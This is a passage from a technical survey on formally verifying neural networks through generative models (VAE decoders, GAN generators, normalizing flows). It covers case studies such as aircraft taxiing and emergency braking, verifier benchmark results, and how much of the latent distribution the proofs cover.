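The term with b accounts for the shift in the mean and the term with σ for the noise in the two draws. Barrett and colleagues also derive another tail bound and use whichever bound is better. Fixing σ, rather than letting it vary with x, gives the same guarantee for every image, and its strength is known before training.

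The guarantee is weak at the settings Barrett and colleagues tested. With a = b = 5, ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and r = 8, the reconstruction is guaranteed to move by at most 8 with probability one half if ‖h‖ is below about 0.22. In an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change h of that size, spread evenly, alters each pixel by 0.008, while r = 8 allows each reconstructed pixel to move by 0.29. Barrett and colleagues accept that their bounds are often loose. They also found that they could do little to strengthen them, because constants below about five damaged the reconstructions too much, and VAEs with constants above about ten were no more robust than ordinary ones.

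The constrained encoders also spread images widely over the latent space, so their encodings overlap little with the prior. A box that covers most of the prior could then miss the encodings of many real images. Giving more weight to the training term that pulls the encodings towards the prior reduced this problem.

*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CIVET, a method that requires neither Lipschitz limits nor a fixed spread. CIVET starts with all images within a small pixel distance of a training image and propagates this set through the encoder, which gives an interval for each mean and each spread. It then looks for a *support set*, a latent box that contains at least a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%, under every normal distribution whose means and spreads lie in those intervals. Finally, it uses interval arithmetic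 to bound the reconstruction error over the box. For every image in the starting set, the error stays below this bound with at least the chosen probability.

The support set is easy to compute because the worst case is always the largest spread with the mean at one end of its interval. In a one-dimensional example from Xu and colleagues, the mean lies between 0 and 1 and the spread between 1 and 2, so the 95% support set runs from −3.54 to 4.54. With k latent dimensions, the interval in each dimension must contain 0.95^(1/k) of the probability. Their digit model has 32 latent dimensions, so even if the encoder's output were known exactly, the box would have to extend 3.2 spreads either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for one dimension.

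During training, CIVET minimises the error bound over three nested boxes, which hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability, and gives the smallest box the most weight. For handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by 0.1, CIVET training gave a certified mean squared error of 0.0089, compared with 0.1426 for standard training. The error on unaltered images rose only from 0.0023 to 0.0027. Part of the improvement comes from tighter bounds. The strongest attack produced an error of 0.0873 on the standard VAE, against a certified 0.1426, and 0.0078 on the CIVET-trained VAE, against a certified 0.0089.

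CIVET's certified error on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, was 0.0153 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, against 0.0267 for a Lipschitz-constrained VAE. The Lipschitz method did slightly better on digits with changes of up to 0.3, at 0.0486 against 0.0507. Training CIVET on CIFAR-10 took 296 minutes, compared with 45 for standard training. Using only the 95% box cut the training time to 86 minutes but raised the certified error to 0.0219.

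Both methods certify the autoencoder alone, not the autoencoder composed with a classifier. A reconstruction can be close to the original in mean squared error and still receive the wrong label, and a classifier may ignore a large error in the background. But the support set is an ordinary latent box, so a verifier could try to prove C(G(z)) = y on it. A successful proof would show that, for every altered image in the chosen set, the classifier labels the reconstruction correctly with at least 95% probability. Xu and colleagues did not test this; they measured only the quality of the decoder's output.

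## GAN generators

A GAN generator is convenient to verify because it makes an image from a short latent vector in one pass. The discriminator is not used to make images, so people normally discard it before verification, and it adds no layers to C(G(z)).

One drawback of GANs for verification is that training doesn't require the generator to be able to produce every real image. Training only rewards it for images that the discriminator accepts as real, so a generator can do well while making only a narrow range of images, a failure called mode collapse. Another drawback is that a GAN has no encoder, so checking whether the generator can make a given photograph means searching the latent space for the closest match.

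### A small generator for a taxiing aircraft

Katz and colleagues study a Cessna that taxis down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each picture, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. The steering angle is then

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂,

where the hats mark the network's estimates.

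The 10,000 training pictures came from a flight simulator. All were taken along one 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The controller takes greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, so Katz and colleagues shrank the pictures to that size. Their generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers and returns the 128 pixels. The latent numbers account for what changes as the aircraft moves along the runway, such as how much of the dashed centreline is in view.

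They first trained a convolutional GAN, which made good images. But most verifiers at the time required fully connected networks with piecewise linear activations, so they replaced its generator with a smaller one that had four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. They tried two ways of training this replacement.

One approach, adversarial training, kept the discriminator from the convolutional GAN and trained the small generator to fool it. The small generator suffered mode collapse and seemed to produce only views from between two dashes of the centreline.

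The other way was supervised, and is a form of distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one. Both generators received the same state s and latent vector z, and training minimised the average of

‖G_conv(z, s) − G_small(z, s)‖₁ − λ·D(G_small(z, s), s).

The first term is the pixel difference between the two images. The second is a small bonus, with λ = 0.007, for images that the discriminator D accepts. This network did not collapse. A likely reason is that omitting a dash now directly increases the loss whenever the convolutional generator draws a dash for the same z. A discriminator, by contrast, may accept a picture without a dash because many real pictures have none.

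To compare the two small generators, Katz and colleagues took each training image and searched for the closest image the generator could make for the same state. Verification software can solve this optimisation problem over z. The distances were smaller and varied less for the supervised generator. In its worst match, the line at the edge of the runway was at a slightly wrong angle, while the adversarial generator's worst match was missing large parts of a centreline dash.

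The proof therefore applies to the copy, not the convolutional GAN. This matters little, because the convolutional GAN is only a stand-in for the real runway, and the comparison with training images used the copy. The training images show only one stretch of runway, which is a more serious limit. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

For the proof, they divided the ranges of p and θ into 128 intervals each, giving 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. They computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in each cell and all latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. To do this, they used DeepZ, a bound propagation method that describes each layer's possible outputs by linear expressions with shared variables, and split the four-dimensional input box until the result was within 0.0001 of the true optimum. They then used the equations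 of motion to find the cells that the aircraft might reach one step later.

Following these transitions from cell to cell gives guarantees about the aircraft's whole path. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. A backward calculation found a large set of starting cells from which the aircraft never leaves the runway. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and probably doesn't have time to turn.

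### Following the aircraft over several steps

This method overestimates where the aircraft can go, partly because it combines the largest steering angle with the largest heading error, and partly because it rounds up to whole cells after every step. If the reachable region touches one corner of a cell, the next step starts from the entire cell.

Cai and colleagues reduced both errors for the same generator and controller. They had been unable to add the equations of motion as a layer because of the tangent function, so they used nnenum, a verifier that can work through the ReLU cases exactly and keep the linear relation between inputs and outputs in each case. They replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus a margin for its error. They also analysed two control steps as one network (unrolling) to round less often.

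From a single starting cell, the earlier method found 55 cells that the aircraft might occupy after two steps. The new method found 40 when it rounded after each step (the one-step version) and 25 when it unrolled both steps (the two-step version). From a large starting region, the reachable set eventually stopped changing, at 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with the one-step version and 240 with the two-step version.

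This difference can affect whether a proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, both new methods succeeded but the earlier one failed.

Analysing every cell took about 51 machine-hours with the one-step method and 3,955 with the more precise two-step method, 77 times as long. The ratio is rough because the machines differed. The second step doubles the depth of the network and adds two latent numbers, since the view may change between pictures. Cai and colleagues stopped at two steps for this system, even though its generator has only about a thousand ReLUs.

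Verifiers also struggled with the same small network in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024), which considers an aircraft that adjusts its steering continuously instead of once a second. In each cell, the study approximates the composed network by a linear function plus an error margin, then uses a verifier to try to prove that the network stays within that margin. For about 80% of the cells, α,β-CROWN and nnenum found neither a proof nor a counterexample, although α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect that the queries are difficult because they relate the network's output to its input. They calculate that the aircraft stays on the runway from 84% of the state space, but this figure depends on linear approximations that the verifiers had confirmed in only a minority of cells.

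Questions of this kind became the LinearizeNN benchmark, which several tools solved completely in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list a total time limit of 15 hours, an average of 15 minutes per question. These results suggest that the tools have improved greatly since 2024, although the benchmark's questions may be easier than the average cell.

### Larger generators for emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also verified a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle ahead. Its controller sets the braking force from a camera image and the car's speed. The generator takes the distance to the vehicle and four latent numbers, and returns a 32 × 32 pixel image.

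Cai and colleagues verified two generators, one convolutional and one transformer, directly, without distilling them into smaller networks. The convolutional version uses grey images, and its generator and controller together have eight convolutional layers. The transformer version uses colour images and has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers. Its images have 3,072 pixel values, 24 times as many as the runway images.

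Exact analysis was infeasible because the networks were large and had curved activation functions. But the car's equations of motion are linear, so this time adding them as a layer worked, and α,β-CROWN could bound the car's next distance and speed. Cai and colleagues used simulations to guess which cells the car could reach, then widened the guess until the verifier proved that the car could not end up outside it.

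The state space covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and is divided into 10,000 cells. The table shows how many of these cells each method proved safe, meaning that the car always stops before a collision.

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
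| Convolutional, 20 images per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 images per second, but its main text is consistent only with the order shown here.

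At 20 images per second, the one-step method could not prove any state safe, not even that of an almost stationary car 60 metres from the obstacle, because it rounds the car's position to whole cells. The slowest cells include speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, so the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres between images. Although a cell is 60 centimetres long, a car near the boundary may still cross into the next one. The method then assumes that the car could be anywhere in the new cell, including at its far end, and this error repeats until the calculation allows a collision.

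Unrolling several steps and controlling the car less often both reduce the number of roundings. At 5 images per second instead of 20, the car brakes slightly worse and 154 more cells turned out to be unsafe in simulations, but the three-step method proved more than twice as many cells safe.

The choice of generator had almost no effect on the number of cells proved safe, but a large effect on computing time. At 10 images per second, the three-step method proved 5,739 cells safe for the convolutional version and 5,707 for the transformer. The one-step method took 125 hours for the convolutional version (45 seconds per cell) and 2,631 hours for the transformer (about 16 minutes per cell). With three steps, the totals rose to 374 and 3,609 hours. Unrolling therefore increased computing time much less with bound propagation than with exact analysis of the taxiing aircraft, although the two systems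 differ in other ways too.

### How much of the latent distribution the proofs cover

The braking system uses larger images and deeper networks than the aircraft taxiing system, but Cai and colleagues verified it on a far smaller latent set.

| | Taxiing aircraft | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 8 × 16, grey | 32 × 32, grey or colour |
| Generator | Four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs | Convolutional, with or without self-attention |
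| Latent numbers | 2, uniform between −1 and 1 | 4, standard normal |
| Verified range of each | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Latent coverage | 64% | 0.0000004% |

A standard normal number falls between −0.01 and 0.01 with probability 0.00798. The probability that all four components of a latent vector do is 0.00798⁴, or about 4 in a billion. Sampling from the braking generator in the usual way would take about 250 million latent vectors, on average, to get one that the proof covers.

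Cai and colleagues verified generators with larger networks and larger images, but they did not show that the car brakes safely for most of the images those generators produce. With all four latent numbers so close to zero, the generator probably draws almost the same scene for a given distance. The proof covers thousands of combinations of distance and speed, but hardly any variation in the look of the vehicle ahead, the light or the background. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that wider latent ranges will require more scalable methods.

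Reaching 64% coverage with four standard normal latent variables would take a range of about ±1.6 for each, 160 times as wide as the ±0.01 that Cai and colleagues use. If the bounds were tight enough only on latent boxes of ±0.01, each cell would need more than 600 million boxes. The verifier may well work on larger boxes, but Cai and colleagues report no results for them.

The missing 36% of latent coverage in the taxiing study is less of a problem than it looks. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range because latent numbers near ±1 often produced images with visible flaws, and narrowing it hardly affected how closely the generator could match the training images. Defining the generator as the narrowed version would raise its latent coverage to 100%. The same argument would be unconvincing for the braking system, because almost all the latent vectors used to train its GAN lie outside the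 verified range.

Coverage can also be much lower when a guarantee concerns a whole journey rather than a single image. The aircraft takes one picture per second, so 16 seconds of taxiing involve 16 latent vectors. If the generator draws each one independently, the probability that all 16 fall within the verified range is 0.64¹⁶, or about 0.08%. If it uses the same latent vector throughout, the probability remains 64%. Neither assumption is quite right, because a real view changes gradually as the aircraft moves.

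### The conditional-GAN benchmark

Cai, ArjomandBigdeli and Bak proposed the contest's cGAN benchmark, which also concerns images of a vehicle ahead. The discriminator stays in the composed network as the downstream network C. It classifies images as real or generated and also estimates the distance to the vehicle. The property requires this estimate to stay close to the distance requested from the generator. Since the two networks were trained together, a proof shows only that these distances agree, and both networks could be wrong about real photographs.

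Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, report these results for the benchmark's 21 questions:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| NeuralSAT | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| NNV | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Marabou | 0 | 13 | 13 |

The benchmark contains images of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, and both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Because α,β-CROWN settled every question, it must have handled both image sizes and both architectures, including the largest network, which has 68 million parameters. Its answer for that network may have been a counterexample rather than a proof. The totals don't show which sizes the other tools failed on.

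Marabou found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but no proofs. A tool can find a counterexample just by running the network many times, but this doesn't help with a proof.

The benchmark remained in the contest in later years, as *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) record. Eleven tools entered it in 2026, up from six in 2023, but the best result among tools that compute guaranteed bounds was one counterexample short of the 2023 total. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter checks on counterexamples in 2026, which may explain the difference. NNV produced three proofs in 2023 and none in 2026.

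These results show no clear progress on GANs since 2023, but the benchmark left almost no room for improvement. A harder version could use wider latent ranges. If the benchmark's four latent numbers are standard normal, as in the braking study, even a range of ±0.1 for each would cover only about 0.004% of the images the generator produces.

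## VAE decoders

A verifier uses the generator's layers, its weights and the latent set Z, but not how the weights were trained. Suppose a VAE decoder and a GAN generator have the same layers and number of latent inputs, and the decoder outputs its mean image. For a given Z and classifier C, a verifier then encodes C(G(z)) the same way for both, with the same number of ReLUs and the same worst-case running time.

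A VAE decoder and a GAN generator still have different weights, which determine how many ReLUs are unstable and how loose the bounds become. But so do two GANs trained from different random starting points. A VAE is easier to verify only if its training tends to produce weights that give fewer unstable ReLUs and tighter bounds, or if it helps people choose a better latent set.

### What the encoder and the training penalty change

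The encoder can map a photograph to a latent point around which Z is placed, or map two photographs to the endpoints of a line segment that serves as Z. If the photographs are fixed, the encoder's outputs are constants that define Z, so the encoder adds no layers to the composed network.

An encoder is a convenience that usually comes with a VAE, but people can also add one to a GAN. Mirman and colleagues did so by adapting CycleGAN, a GAN design that translates between two kinds of data, to translate between photographs and latent vectors.

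The training penalty is more specific to VAEs. For a latent number to which the encoder gives mean μ and spread σ, it is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is zero when the encoder returns exactly the standard normal prior, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. A mean of 0 with a spread of 0.1 costs about 1.8, and a mean of 3 with a spread of 1 costs 4.5. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight β, to the reconstruction error.

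If β is too small, the encodings of real images may overlap little with the prior, as happened with the constrained encoders of Barrett and colleagues. A box with high latent coverage may then consist mostly of latent vectors that the decoder was not trained on, and a proof can fail because the decoder turns them into strange images.

If β is too large, the encoder may return μ = 0 and σ = 1 in some dimension for every image, and the decoder's output then stops depending on that latent number. Widening Z in that dimension raises the coverage with almost no extra work for the verifier, but it adds no new images to the proof.

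### Following a line through the network

Mirman and colleagues use ApproxLine to analyze the line between two encoded photographs. It follows the line through the network as a chain of straight segments, rather than enclosing the generated images in one convex set.

An affine layer maps a straight piece to another straight piece, so ApproxLine only has to compute the new endpoints. A ReLU layer can bend a piece wherever the input to one of its units changes sign. If that input is a at the first endpoint and b at the second, with opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction a/(a − b) of the way from the first to the second. ApproxLine cuts the piece at every crossing. The layer is linear on each part, so applying it to the endpoints of each part gives the exact result.

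Each piece also has a weight, the probability that a point drawn uniformly from the original line ends up on it. The whole line starts with a weight of 1, and each cut divides a piece's weight in proportion to length.

For example, let z be uniform between −1 and 3, and let the generator make two pixels, x₁ = max(0, z) and x₂ = max(0, 1 − z). The ReLU inputs change sign at z = 0 and z = 1, which splits the range of z into three pieces. The classifier is right when its margin m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ is positive.

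| Range of z | Weight | Image at the start | Image at the end | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.25 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.5 throughout |
| 1 to 3 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 1.5 to −0.5 |

The property holds on all of the first two pieces and on three quarters of the third, so the probability that it holds is exactly 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.875.

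A real decoder can produce enough pieces to fill the computer's memory. ApproxLine then replaces some neighbouring pieces with the smallest box that contains them, adds up their weights, and uses interval arithmetic to pass the box through the remaining layers. Merging the first two pieces in the example gives the box 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, with a weight of 0.5. This box includes the image (1, 2), which the generator cannot make and whose margin is −0.5. It also includes images with a positive margin, so the box may contribute anything from 0 to 0.5 to the probability that the property holds. That probability now lies between 0.375 and 0.875. A single box around the whole line would give only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

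ApproxLine merges short neighbouring pieces, and only in chains of more than 1,000 points. In the main experiment, only about the shortest 2% of pieces were eligible. If the method still runs out of memory, it restarts with coarser settings.

That experiment used 64 × 64 colour photographs of celebrities. The adversarially trained decoder has 32 latent inputs and 74,128 neurons. The downstream detector has 24,676 neurons and detects 40 attributes, such as baldness. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, Mirman and colleagues bounded the share of the line on which the detector's answers stay the same. The upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and the calculation took under 30 seconds on one graphics card. Keeping every piece often exhausted the card's 12 gigabytes of memory, and a convex method was faster but proved nothing.

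Random sampling often reached the 60-second limit, but Mirman and colleagues required an interval 0.002 wide at 99.99% confidence, which can take up to 3.8 million draws. An interval 0.02 wide would need a hundredth as many. ApproxLine is most useful when the bounds must be very narrow or hold with certainty.

Verification can also show which attributes change. In one test, Mirman and colleagues moved a face along the latent direction for "moustache". The detector provably gave the same answer along the whole line for 30 of the 40 attributes. For "no beard", its answer stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

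*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a verifier of this kind called GenProve. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduces another method, GCert, which tries to give the lines a clearer meaning. GCert first adjusts the generator so that different changes correspond to perpendicular latent directions, which should allow one feature to change without affecting the others. It then finds the latent vector of a given image and gives an existing verifier a line that starts at that vector. The code, in *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, supports GenProve among other verifiers.

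### Proofs over boxes

Serrano and colleagues verify boxes instead of lines, with a far smaller decoder. Their 10,000 training images came from a driving simulator. They cropped each image, converted it to black and white and shrank it to 16 × 16 pixels. The decoder takes the car's distance from a lane marker and its angle to the marker. It has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and a sigmoid output.

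In the first experiment, the distance and angle are the decoder's only inputs, so it is an ordinary supervised network rather than part of a VAE. The downstream network has 64 tanh units and must estimate the distance to within 25 centimetres. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. The solver dReal proved the property in 218 of them, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. This took 208 hours, with up to five cells checked at once.

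The second experiment uses a conditional VAE with one latent number, which controls the width of a gap in the painted line. Serrano and colleagues had to keep the encoder very small to prevent the latent number from also carrying information about the car's position. They limited the latent number to between −0.1 and 0.1, which covers about 8% of draws from a standard normal prior. They also reduced the range of distances from 2.6 metres to 25 centimetres and doubled the permitted error. Even so, dReal proved a smaller share of the cells, 89 out of 242, and found counterexamples in 88. The extra latent number may not be the only reason, because the downstream network also changed.

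In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues cover nearly the whole latent distribution, but with an even simpler decoder, which they attach to the front of a small classifier for images of clothing. One of the 20 properties they test is that whenever the classifier labels an image as a sneaker, it also ranks "sandal" above "shirt". Without the decoder, such a property has to hold for every possible image, including random noise, and none of the three verifiers they tried proved any of the properties.

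For the verifiers, Toledo and colleagues used a decoder with two latent inputs and one hidden layer of 24 ReLUs. They replaced the sigmoid output with a straight ramp from 0 to 1,

max(0, 1 − max(0, 0.5 − 0.25x)),

which ReLU verifiers can encode exactly. The ramp takes two ReLUs per pixel, or 1,568 for a 28 × 28 image, so the output contains far more ReLUs than the hidden layer. Each latent number ranged from −3 to 3, which gives a latent coverage of 99.5%. The verifier nnenum then produced 25 proofs. Since each tool ran five times on every property, these may represent as few as five different properties.

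Toledo and colleagues also suggest that a radius of 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single normal variable. Their larger models have 512 latent variables, and limiting each to ±3 would cover only about 25% of draws.

In their tests, the size of the box strongly affected how often a search algorithm found counterexamples. With an eight-dimensional latent space, the algorithm found them in 25 of 100 runs when each latent number could vary by ±0.25, and in 95 when it could vary by ±1.25. Latent coverage rose from about 2 in a million to 15%. Many of the properties therefore fail on the larger box even though the search found no violation on the smaller one.

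The decoder also made the counterexamples more realistic. Toledo and colleagues scored each one by how well a larger VAE could reconstruct it, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The median score rose from below 0.1 without the decoder to above 0.6 with it. This measure may favour images that come from another VAE, but the difference was also visible. Most counterexamples found without the decoder looked like noise, while many of those found with it resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

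### Sigmoid outputs

Replacing the sigmoid with a ramp is simple if one trains the decoder for verification. Making this change to an existing decoder would produce a different network, and the proof would not apply to the original. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the sigmoids and tighten the bounds on them only where necessary.

Their generators are conditional VAEs with eight latent variables. Each learned a particular change to images, such as shear for handwritten digits or fog for small colour photographs. The output layer has one sigmoid per pixel value, 784 for the digits and 3,072 for the photographs.

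The method first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines and runs the verifier Marabou. If Marabou returns a counterexample, the method checks whether every pixel matches the real sigmoid.

Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −4 and 4. A straight upper bound may allow an output of 0.6 at an input of 0, where the true value is 0.5. A counterexample that uses 0.6 is spurious. To rule it out, the method adds an upper bound made of two lines that meet at the true point (0, 0.5), then runs Marabou again. It adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round.

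Wu and colleagues measured the largest δ for which each method could prove that the label stays the same. The table gives averages over 100 correctly classified images, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt. Rows for the same kind of image use the same classifier.

| Images and generator | Bounds only | Plus ReLU splits | Plus sigmoid refinement | Time with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 200 hidden units | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 84 s |
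| Digits, 400 hidden units | 0.080 | 0.106 | 0.118 | 115 s |
| Photographs, 1 × 1 filters | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 141 s |
| Photographs, 3 × 3 filters | 0.131 | 0.180 | 0.194 | 113 s |

Refinement helped in every case, but splitting ReLUs accounted for most of the improvement over bounds alone. Refinement also made the calculation several times slower. For the first row, ReLU splits alone took about 8 seconds. Adding finer bounds to every sigmoid from the start was worse than waiting for counterexamples, and gave a δ of 0.137 on the first row, slightly less than with no refinement.

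These values of δ correspond to very low coverage. Marabou takes linear conditions on its inputs, so the latent set is presumably a box. If each of eight standard normal numbers can vary by ±0.157, the box contains about 6 in 100 million draws. At ±0.5, it contains about 5 in 10,000.

At δ = 0.5, the result depended on the kind of change. Wu and colleagues proved that 89 of 100 digits kept their label under changes in brightness, but proved this for none under shear. They certified 94 photographs under blur and 11 under fog. Each kind of change has its own generator, so the same δ can mean a small visible difference in one case and a large one in another.

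They also tested classifiers trained in different ways. At δ = 0.1 under shear, they certified 62.4% of images for an ordinary classifier and 86.6% for one whose training included altered images. Accuracy on generated images did not predict these results well. Classifiers trained with two other methods had similar accuracies, 78.7% and 79.5%, but the shares of images certified were 37.0% and 73.8%.

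There is some reason for caution about the proofs, because Wu and colleagues also used this refinement on a nine-layer sigmoid network, apparently the one for which Shi and colleagues showed that some of Marabou's proofs must be wrong. The error may be limited to that network, but the image results are worth checking independently.

Newer methods address the same difficulty in other ways. The branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues (2024) splits sigmoids directly, and Xu and colleagues (2025) train VAEs to have tighter bounds. Another option is to drop the decoder and use a small network that takes the latent vector as input.

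### Comparing VAEs and GANs at equal size

Toledo and colleagues compare a VAE and a GAN on a network that steers a drone from 200 × 200 pixel images. Both generators have 512 latent dimensions, but they list 4,608 neurons for the VAE decoder and 3,840,000 for the GAN generator. They only searched for counterexamples, because the verifiers could not handle networks of this size. The search found 28 violations in 50 runs with the VAE and 9 in 50 runs with the GAN, but these counts don't measure how hard a proof would be. The GAN may produce fewer images that cause violations, or its size may make them harder to find.

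Mirman and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They trained two VAEs and two adversarial autoencoders, with 32 or 64 latent dimensions, and used the same encoder and decoder architectures for both kinds. Each model interpolated between a face and its mirror image. ApproxLine took 30 to 50 seconds for each model, and the widest gap between its bounds was below 0.000003. The adversarial model with 64 latent dimensions preserved the most attributes, but this describes the images it makes rather than how hard it is to verify.

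These times fit the view that architecture matters much more than the type of training. But the test used only one face, and a line rather than a box. Differences in the weights could have a larger effect on a box, because each unstable ReLU can loosen the bounds across several latent dimensions.

Comparisons between separate studies are much less reliable. Serrano and colleagues' decoder has 128 ReLUs, and their solver needed at least half an hour per cell on average. The GAN generator for the taxiing aircraft has 1,024 ReLUs, yet Cai and colleagues' one-step method took only about 11 seconds per cell. This doesn't show that GANs are easier to verify. Serrano and colleagues used a general-purpose solver on a network with sigmoid and tanh units, while Cai and colleagues used a tool designed for ReLU networks on a network with only ReLUs. The cells and the properties also differed.

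A generator's size affects the provable δ even when all the generators are VAEs. In tests by Wu and colleagues, doubling the size of the digit generator's hidden layer reduced δ by about a quarter, from 0.157 to 0.118. Part of this reduction could come from how each generator scales its latent set.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of VAE or GAN training on proofs over a box. A direct test would give both generators the same layers and output activation, choose latent boxes with equal coverage, and compare the number of unstable ReLUs and the time per proof. It would also need several training runs of each method, since two runs of the same method can produce networks where one is harder to verify than the other.

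## Normalizing flows

A VAE decoder and a GAN generator can have exactly the same layers, but a normalizing flow can't share them because each of its layers has to be invertible. Most flows use *coupling layers*, which divide their inputs into two groups and copy the first group to the output. A small network, the conditioner, uses the first group to compute how much to change the second. Because the output still contains the first group, one can run the conditioner again and reverse the change, so the conditioner itself doesn't have to be invertible.

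An additive coupling layer adds the conditioner's output to the second group. With two latent numbers and a single ReLU as the conditioner, it gives the generator

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + max(0, z₁).

The inverse subtracts the same term: z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ − max(0, x₁).

If z₁ is negative, the layer copies both numbers, and if z₁ is positive, it copies z₁ and sets x₂ to z₁ + z₂. The layer is linear on each side of z₁ = 0 and the two formulas agree there, so it is piecewise affine. Its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the negative side and rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the positive side. The determinant is 1 in both cases. Its absolute value is the factor by which a layer changes areas (or volumes, in higher dimensions), so this layer shears a shape without changing its area.

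The determinant also gives the density of an image. A generator that doubles every area spreads the same probability over twice the space, which halves the density. In general,

p(x) = p(z)/|det ∂x/∂z|,

which is the change-of-variables rule written with the generator's own Jacobian instead of the inverse's. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal numbers. The image (1, 1) has the latent vector (1, 0) and a density of 0.097, and the image (1, 0) has the latent vector (1, −1) and a density of 0.059.

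### Benefits and costs of invertibility

Under a flow, every image has exactly one latent vector, and one inverse pass finds it. A GAN requires a search to find a latent vector, and a VAE's encoder gives only an approximate one. If a verifier checks the classifier separately and returns an image as a counterexample, an inverse pass through the flow shows whether the image's latent vector lies in Z. If it doesn't, the counterexample is a false alarm.

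But invertibility doesn't tighten the bounds that produce false alarms. If z₁ and z₂ both range from −1 to 1 in the example, then x₁ lies between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 2. These ranges are as tight as possible for each pixel, and they form a box of area 6. The layer preserves area, so the images the generator can make from the latent set Z fill an area of only 4. The rest of the box contains images such as (−1, 2), whose latent vector lies outside Z.

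Even a layer followed by its own inverse gives loose bounds. The second output is then

z₂ + max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₁),

which is just z₂ and lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2. Linear bounds do better, but the best they can reach is −1.5 to 1.5, because the method relaxes the two ReLUs separately and makes no use of the fact that they are equal.

Another drawback of flows is their high latent dimension, which is 784 for a flow that generates 28 × 28 grey images. Katz and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues verified latent boxes with two, four and eight dimensions. Splitting the latent set is reasonable at those sizes but not at 784, so a complete verifier has to split on ReLUs instead.

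### Flows that a verifier can encode exactly

A verifier based on linear arithmetic, such as Marabou, can encode an additive coupling layer exactly if the conditioner is a ReLU network. It can't do this for RealNVP and Glow, two well-known flows that use affine coupling. An affine coupling layer scales the second group as well as shifting it:

x₂ = z₂·exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁),

where s and t are outputs of the conditioner. The exponential keeps the factor positive, so the layer is always invertible. The determinant in this two-variable case is exp(s(z₁)), which changes with z₁.

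Even if s and t are ReLU networks, a verifier has to enclose both exp(s(z₁)) and its product with z₂ between linear bounds. If s(z₁) = z₁ and z₁ lies between −1 and 1, exp(s(z₁)) ranges from 0.37 to 2.72. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke et al., 2025) describes an anomaly detector that clips s to between −1.9 and 1.9 for numerical stability. Even with clipping, one layer can multiply a number by 6.7, and four such layers by about 2,000.

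Flows also need layers that mix the two groups, since a coupling layer never changes the first group. A common choice is an affine map with a matrix M = LU. L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and U is upper triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so M has an inverse. The determinant of M is the product of U's diagonal entries and doesn't depend on the input.

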